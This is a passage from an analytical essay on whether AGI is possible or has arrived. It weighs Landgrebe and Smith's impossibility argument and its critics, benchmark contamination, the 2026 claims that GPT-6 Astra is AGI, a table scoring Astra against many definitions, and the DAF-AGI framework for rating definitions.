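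Landgrebe and Smith cite similar evidence about other tests. Deng and colleagues hid wrong options from multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess the missing options, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting such exposure is reliable in every setting. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models, some companies privately tested many versions and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith attribute this finding to Singh and colleagues, but the paper in their reference list, *Protecting human cognition in the age of AI*, seems to be the wrong one.

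The audits are a good reason to distrust a high score on a public benchmark, but they don't show that AI systems lack the abilities being tested. Landgrebe and Smith agree, saying that the audits weaken the evidence for general intelligence but are not evidence that it is impossible. They also accept that models make measurable, "if more modest", progress on tests that are harder to contaminate. In a footnote, they describe language models as very effective for programming when people review the output carefully.

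### From "cannot be modelled" to "cannot be matched"

A critic can accept premises 1 and 2 and still reject the conclusion, because premise 3 does not follow from a definition based on what a machine does. Rapaport quotes the book's claim that the only way to achieve human-level intelligence is "to create a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system". He replies that AI researchers want something that does the same things as a mind, without necessarily copying a brain. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

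The book's definition of "adequate" makes the difficulty clearer, because adequacy depends on the requirements. If the requirement is to predict everything a particular lawyer's brain will do, premise 2 is plausible but premise 3 is not, since a machine could draft leases as well as the lawyer without predicting the lawyer's next sentence. If the requirement is to draft leases that well, premise 3 is true almost by definition, because a model is adequate if engineers can use it to build such a machine. But premise 2 then amounts to the claim that nobody can build one, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The same problem arises for any list of tasks, however long.

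Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, compare what machines can do to a weather forecast, which reproduces the weather only partially. This comparison supports their critics more than it supports them, because forecasting programs predict tomorrow's weather better than a person looking at the sky, even though nobody can model the atmosphere completely.

Simon makes a related point that researchers can build a model hurricane that behaves as hurricanes typically do, even though it may be impossible to predict exactly where a particular hurricane will go. Likewise, an AGI would need human-level intelligence but wouldn't have to copy a particular person. Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as Landgrebe and Smith's argument requires. For example, someone who doesn't know next month's weather packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If people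 get by on rough rules like this, a machine needs only equally good rules.

Saba objects to premise 3 on different grounds, arguing that people can build systems they cannot model. His example is a program that rewrites itself as it runs. Language models are a more familiar example. Their developers choose a network and a training method but cannot predict all the answers that result.

Landgrebe and Smith have replied to several of these critics. They deny that their argument requires a perfect emulation. In their view, nobody understands how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so nobody knows how to emulate this "at any level of exactness". They agree that the argument about coping, as Simon states it, is flawed, but say it is not their argument. They also say that output resembling a person's does not make a machine intelligent.

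The point about the parrot shows what people don't know today, and Saba objects that builders may not need to know it. The point about output would be a good answer if Landgrebe and Smith defined intelligence by its inner workings, as Block does. But a machine that coped with the world's problems as well as people do would meet the second half of their definition of AGI, whatever went on inside it.

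Their deeper reason for premise 2 is that mathematics can describe only regularities. But if a new situation had nothing in common with earlier ones, a person's experience would be as useless as a machine's training data. People who cope with unfamiliar situations must be relying on something those situations share with earlier ones, and Landgrebe and Smith do not show that a machine could never learn it.

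### The predictions so far

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, and therefore that no program can implement such a model. Rapaport reports that they later called mastery of language both necessary and sufficient for AGI. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute imitation games is strong evidence against any claim that machines can't imitate human dialogue at all. But Landgrebe and Smith can still say that small talk with a stranger is far from mastery of language, and the games do not refute this.

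Landgrebe and Smith have also said that nobody can engineer a machine that looks after young children in a playground or answers a heckler with a witty reply. The heckler claim would be easy to test with typed heckles and an audience, but testing the playground claim would require a reliable robot and parents willing to trust it with their children.

Self-driving cars are a harder case for Landgrebe and Smith. According to Saba, they argue that no amount of training data can be enough for such cars, partly because the cars may change how everyone drives. But in 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities. They work in limited areas and their makers keep updating them, so they are not general. However, city traffic has most of the features in the table, and the taxis did not need a complete model of it.

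In the 2026 essay, Landgrebe and Smith make their most specific prediction, that tests with new, secret and constantly changing material will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Read literally, the prediction is already false. There are so many possible 20-word messages that most of the ones people write are new, and models answer them sensibly every day.

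They probably mean sequences that differ from the training data in some deeper way. As evidence, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper on the limits of reasoning models, but it is not evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the private games of ARC-AGI-3 count against the prediction, since those games were new and came without instructions. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that Astra had trained on similar games, which outsiders cannot check. To make the prediction testable, they would have to say before a test how much the test material must differ from anything in the training data.

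## GPT-6 Astra judged by the competing definitions

Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI is impossible. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the head of Nvidia said that it had already arrived with GPT-6 Astra, but neither defined AGI in a way that would let others check the claim. Astra meets some of the definitions that others have proposed and fails some, but most of them require tests that it has never been given.

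### The claims of 2026

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the briefing that people might one day look back on the model as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Goldstuck, in *AI is now superior to humans*, reports that Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and that OpenAI did not call Astra AGI on its launch page. Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

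Brockman had come closer to a definition earlier in the year. R&D World quotes him as saying he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing AGI was here. He expected a "jagged" AGI, brilliant at some things and poor at others, that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This specifies which tasks count and what share of them the system must do, but not how well it must do them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, as summarised in Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?*, he accepted that definitions differ and emphasised a system's behaviour and its ability to learn and adapt. His view is therefore behavioural, but it includes no threshold for counting as AGI.

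Jensen Huang of Nvidia wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia supplied the chips that trained Astra and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre. Their financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but Huang didn't define AGI, so readers have little to assess except his word.

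Huang had made the same claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*). That time the claim came with a criterion, which R&D World describes as an AI agent creating a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), an automated news digest from Observatory Agent Phenomenology, attributes the billion-dollar test to Fridman, so Huang may only have accepted it. One hit app would be weak evidence of generality, because if thousands of agents each released an app, one might succeed by luck. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%.

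Semafor reported in the spring that Gubrud, the physicist who invented the term "AGI", had also said AGI was here. His 1997 definition, which covers industry and war, is much harder to meet than the one about a popular app.

### The case in *Nature* and Feser's reply

Four academics argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that human-level artificial intelligence already exists. The philosopher Edward Feser replied that they had no serious definition of intelligence and therefore no serious account of how to detect it. In a passage that Briggs quotes in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, Feser calls their "cascade of evidence" from what language models can do "a stale appeal to the Turing test". He thinks such a test cannot distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation.

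Feser's point about simulation is close to Block's, and it applies to every purely behavioural definition. Anyone who accepts it will be unpersuaded by Astra's scores, however high. But the point does not show that Astra lacks the abilities a behavioural definition requires.

His point about definitions is less convincing as a general rule. Doctors could recognise diabetes by its symptoms long before they knew what caused it. A definition becomes necessary when a case is borderline and people disagree about the symptoms, as in the dispute over language models.

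### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, assessed Astra against tests that researchers have proposed. According to Diario TI, the assessment separates direct results for Astra, results from earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the society found no comparable evidence. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra an AGI.

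The direct results include the ARC-AGI-3 scores, which ARC Prize measured itself, and several scores that OpenAI reported. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which uses realistic professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step process. TNW reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

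These percentages show a wide range of abilities, but not how well a person would do on the same tasks. A score of 41.4% could be far above or far below the human level, depending on how hard the tasks are for the people who normally do them. Most definitions of AGI compare a system against some standard, so the scores alone are not enough to determine whether Astra meets them.

For Turing's imitation game, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra could probably match GPT-4.5's success in short games, but newer programs are not always better at seeming human. GPT-4o, for example, did worse than ELIZA.

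The society also relies on earlier models for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. Developers cannot explain in detail how a language model produces most of its answers, so nearly every language model passes on a loose reading. On a strict reading, the designers must still be unable to explain the result after a thorough investigation, and it is unclear how long they should keep trying.

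The society lists physical tests such as Wozniak's coffee test and Goertzel's robot student test, as well as benchmarks for Atari games, robots and self-driving cars. Its summary of Astra's results includes none of these. The society says only that some proposed dimensions of intelligence have not been directly evaluated, which does not show that Astra would fail.

### Whose proof was it?

Within days of the two executives' statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the open question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The proof would be an extraordinary achievement if correct, but OpenAI attributes it to an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra formalised and verified the proof afterwards, and the AGI Society notes that the proof still needs independent scrutiny.

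Whether the proof supports the claim about AGI depends on what counts as the system. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so someone could count the internal model's mathematics together with Astra's skill with office software, although that collection might not include a general model. Astra on its own gets credit only for formalising and checking the proof. That work resembles the mathematical task in Marcus and Brundage's bet, but one proof is not enough to pass the task.

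The name "Astra" covers several systems. Astra scored very differently in ARC Prize's two harnesses because one preserved more of its memory than the other. Diario TI reports that OpenAI ran its evaluations in research environments or through its API, and warns that Astra may behave differently in ChatGPT, where it has different instructions and tools. The public version also refuses some advanced cybersecurity tasks that the model can do.

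Which version to judge depends on the purpose. Morris and colleagues count an ability even if safety concerns keep it off the market, so their scheme calls for judging the unrestricted model. A law firm, however, needs to know what its own copy can do. Live Science quotes an executive at Harvey, which sells legal AI software, who said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". That is encouraging for the firm, but it is a business partner's testimonial, not a measurement.

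By the same principle, a model could be an AGI even if nobody outside its company can use it. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned its plan to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Not releasing a model isn't evidence against its abilities, but it makes claims about them much harder for outsiders to check.

### A verdict for each definition

The table compares Astra with the main definitions, using evidence published by early October 2026. "Cannot be tested" means that no practical test could show that Astra meets the definition, although a failure might show that it does not. "Inferred" in the last column means that the verdict follows from the definition's wording and the published evidence, but no evaluator has announced it. Two of the other verdicts come from Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* and Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma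 que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, which reports Gary Marcus's estimate.

| Definition | Evidence on Astra | Verdict | Whose verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: range of tasks | attempts at least as wide a range as the 2023 models they called AGI | met | inferred |
| DeepMind's "Emerging AGI" | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 | met | inferred |
| Forrester's "competent" AGI | learns within a session and builds tools, but collaborates unreliably | met | Forrester |
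| Nilsson's employment test | software alone cannot do physical jobs | not met | inferred |
| Grace and colleagues: every task, better and more cheaply | the tasks include physical ones | not met | inferred |
| Šprogar's 12 requirements | it learned from data before use, but a system must start without knowledge | not met | inferred |
| Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | perhaps one or two done, with eight required | not met | Marcus |
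| Turing's imitation game | results from earlier GPT models only | not tested | AGI Society |
| OpenAI's charter | scores on computer work, but no measure of most paid work | not tested | inferred |
| METR's definition | nothing comparable to the months-long projects it includes | not tested | inferred |
| DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | no ranking among skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | not tested | inferred |
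| Ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues | no published score | not tested, probably not met | inferred |
| Metaculus's two lists | no published run of either full list | not tested | inferred |
| Forecasting Research Institute's definition | no comparison with top professionals in every office occupation | not tested | inferred |
| Gubrud's definition | no results for running factories or armies | not tested | inferred |
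| Wang's definition | adapts during games, but deadlines and scarce computing are untested | not tested | inferred |
| The billion-dollar app | launch demonstrations included a game, but no business | not tested | inferred |
| Block's capacity to reply sensibly | no sample covers every possible conversation | cannot be tested | inferred |
| Legg and Hutter's score | nobody can compute it, and it has no pass mark | cannot be tested | inferred |
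| Chollet's formula | nobody can compute three of its terms | cannot be tested | inferred |
| ARC Prize's criterion that no easy tasks remain | near-perfect on one set of games, in one harness | cannot be tested | inferred |
| Landgrebe and Smith: coping with the world's problems | nobody can list all the problems | cannot be tested | inferred |

Two of the three definitions that Astra meets are so lenient that language models met them in 2023. Someone who relies on those two can truthfully call Astra an AGI, but cannot say that the AGI era began with it. Defending Brockman's timing requires a definition that Astra meets and its predecessors don't.

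OpenAI's charter could provide a definition for judging Astra. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* argues that Astra goes further than any earlier OpenAI model towards the autonomy the charter requires. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 75 and succeeded less often. On AutomationBench, according to Goldstuck, Astra more than doubled Sol's score of 18.1%. But these results compare Astra with another model, not with human workers, and Tech Trenches notes that OpenAI has not shown that Astra meets the charter's definition.

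The verdict under the ten-domain definition is less certain than the others because it rests on an indirect observation. A system needs full marks in every domain, including long-term memory storage, and Diario TI reports that Forrester's analysts saw Astra learn only within a session. If Astra forgets what it learned when the session ends, it would fail whatever its other scores. A harness that saves notes between sessions might help, but Hendrycks and colleagues consider such workarounds a way of hiding the weakness.

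### Too strict or too lenient

Forrester, a research and advisory firm, agrees that Huang's undefined claim was closer to marketing than measurement, but thinks he was right about AGI. Its analysts Brian Hopkins and Mike Gualtieri judge systems by whether they learn, collaborate and build tools. A system can reach their "competent" stage even if a person has to supervise it closely and check its work. DeepMind uses the same word for a much higher standard, matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

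Forrester accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. Its example is Marcus, who helped write the ten-domain definition and then used his ten tasks with Brundage to dispute Huang's claim. The order of events doesn't support the accusation, because Marcus and Brundage agreed their bet on those tasks in December 2024, ten months before the definition appeared. Forrester has a better point about the tasks, since several are beyond almost every professional.

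Marcus correctly objected that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But a post quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI* shows that he found Astra itself impressive and thought it was probably a genuine advance. Marcus estimated that it might meet one or two of the ten criteria, but he is a party to the bet, so his estimate should carry less weight than a ruling by the judges both sides have to accept.

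Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two Australian sceptics with different objections. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that Astra matches all human cognitive abilities. He expects people to find trivial tasks that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Such failures would matter less under the many definitions that require a system to do only "most" tasks.

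Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thinks the public evidence cannot show that Astra is an AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. She points out that what counts as "economically valuable" under OpenAI's charter depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. Her argument is a good reason to withhold a verdict when nobody has named a definition, and it applies equally to the claim that Astra is definitely not an AGI.

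### Scoring the definitions themselves

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, June 2026) proposes DAF-AGI, a framework for rating definitions of AGI rather than AI systems. The rating measures how well a definition could settle a public dispute, so a low rating does not mean that the definition describes intelligence badly.

DAF-AGI uses five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test
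- whether the definition requires breadth, with the domains fixed in advance or tasks the system has not prepared for
- whether it states clearly if the system has to act autonomously
- whether it specifies the comparison standard
- whether results remain comparable when the rules change

A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who profits from a verdict, who certifies it, who can check or appeal it, and who can change the rules. Aguilera Briones does not score the audit or add up the five ratings, because a single number would hide the disagreements the framework is supposed to expose.

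Aguilera Briones applies the criteria to five kinds of definition and to the position that no single definition is possible or desirable. He uses OpenAI's charter as the example of economic definitions, DeepMind's levels for scales of capability, the ten domains for definitions taken from human psychology, and Chollet's work for definitions by skill learning. For definitions by task performance, he constructed his own typical example.

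| Kind of definition | Agreed test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | partial | low | low | low | low |
| Economic work | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| Levels of capability | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| Human psychology | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Skill learning | high | high | partial | high | partial |
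| No single definition | low | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Aguilera Briones then examines a typical argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the task-performance definition can support this conclusion, and only if people accept the chosen tasks as broad enough. The levels, the ten domains and the skill-learning tests do not support it, and the economic definition cannot be applied without evidence about how much human work the systems can replace.

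His explanation is that the argument combines an easy test with a demanding standard. The ten-domain definition also uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard, but it requires a system to match that adult in every domain. The argument makes the same impressive comparison, but only on the tasks that the system does well.

The ratings are one person's judgement, and Aguilera Briones says that independent scorers still need to test them. Two of the "high" ratings for an agreed test look generous. Graders can disagree about the ten domains. ARC-AGI-3 scores are reproducible, but ARC Prize does not accept even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Competent people could therefore agree on Astra's score and still have no rule for deciding whether it is AGI.

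Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 make his argument about skill learning out of date. But he correctly predicted that better results alone would not end the dispute. In September, Astra came close to a perfect score on a test designed to measure progress towards AGI, and people who accepted the score still disagreed about what it meant.
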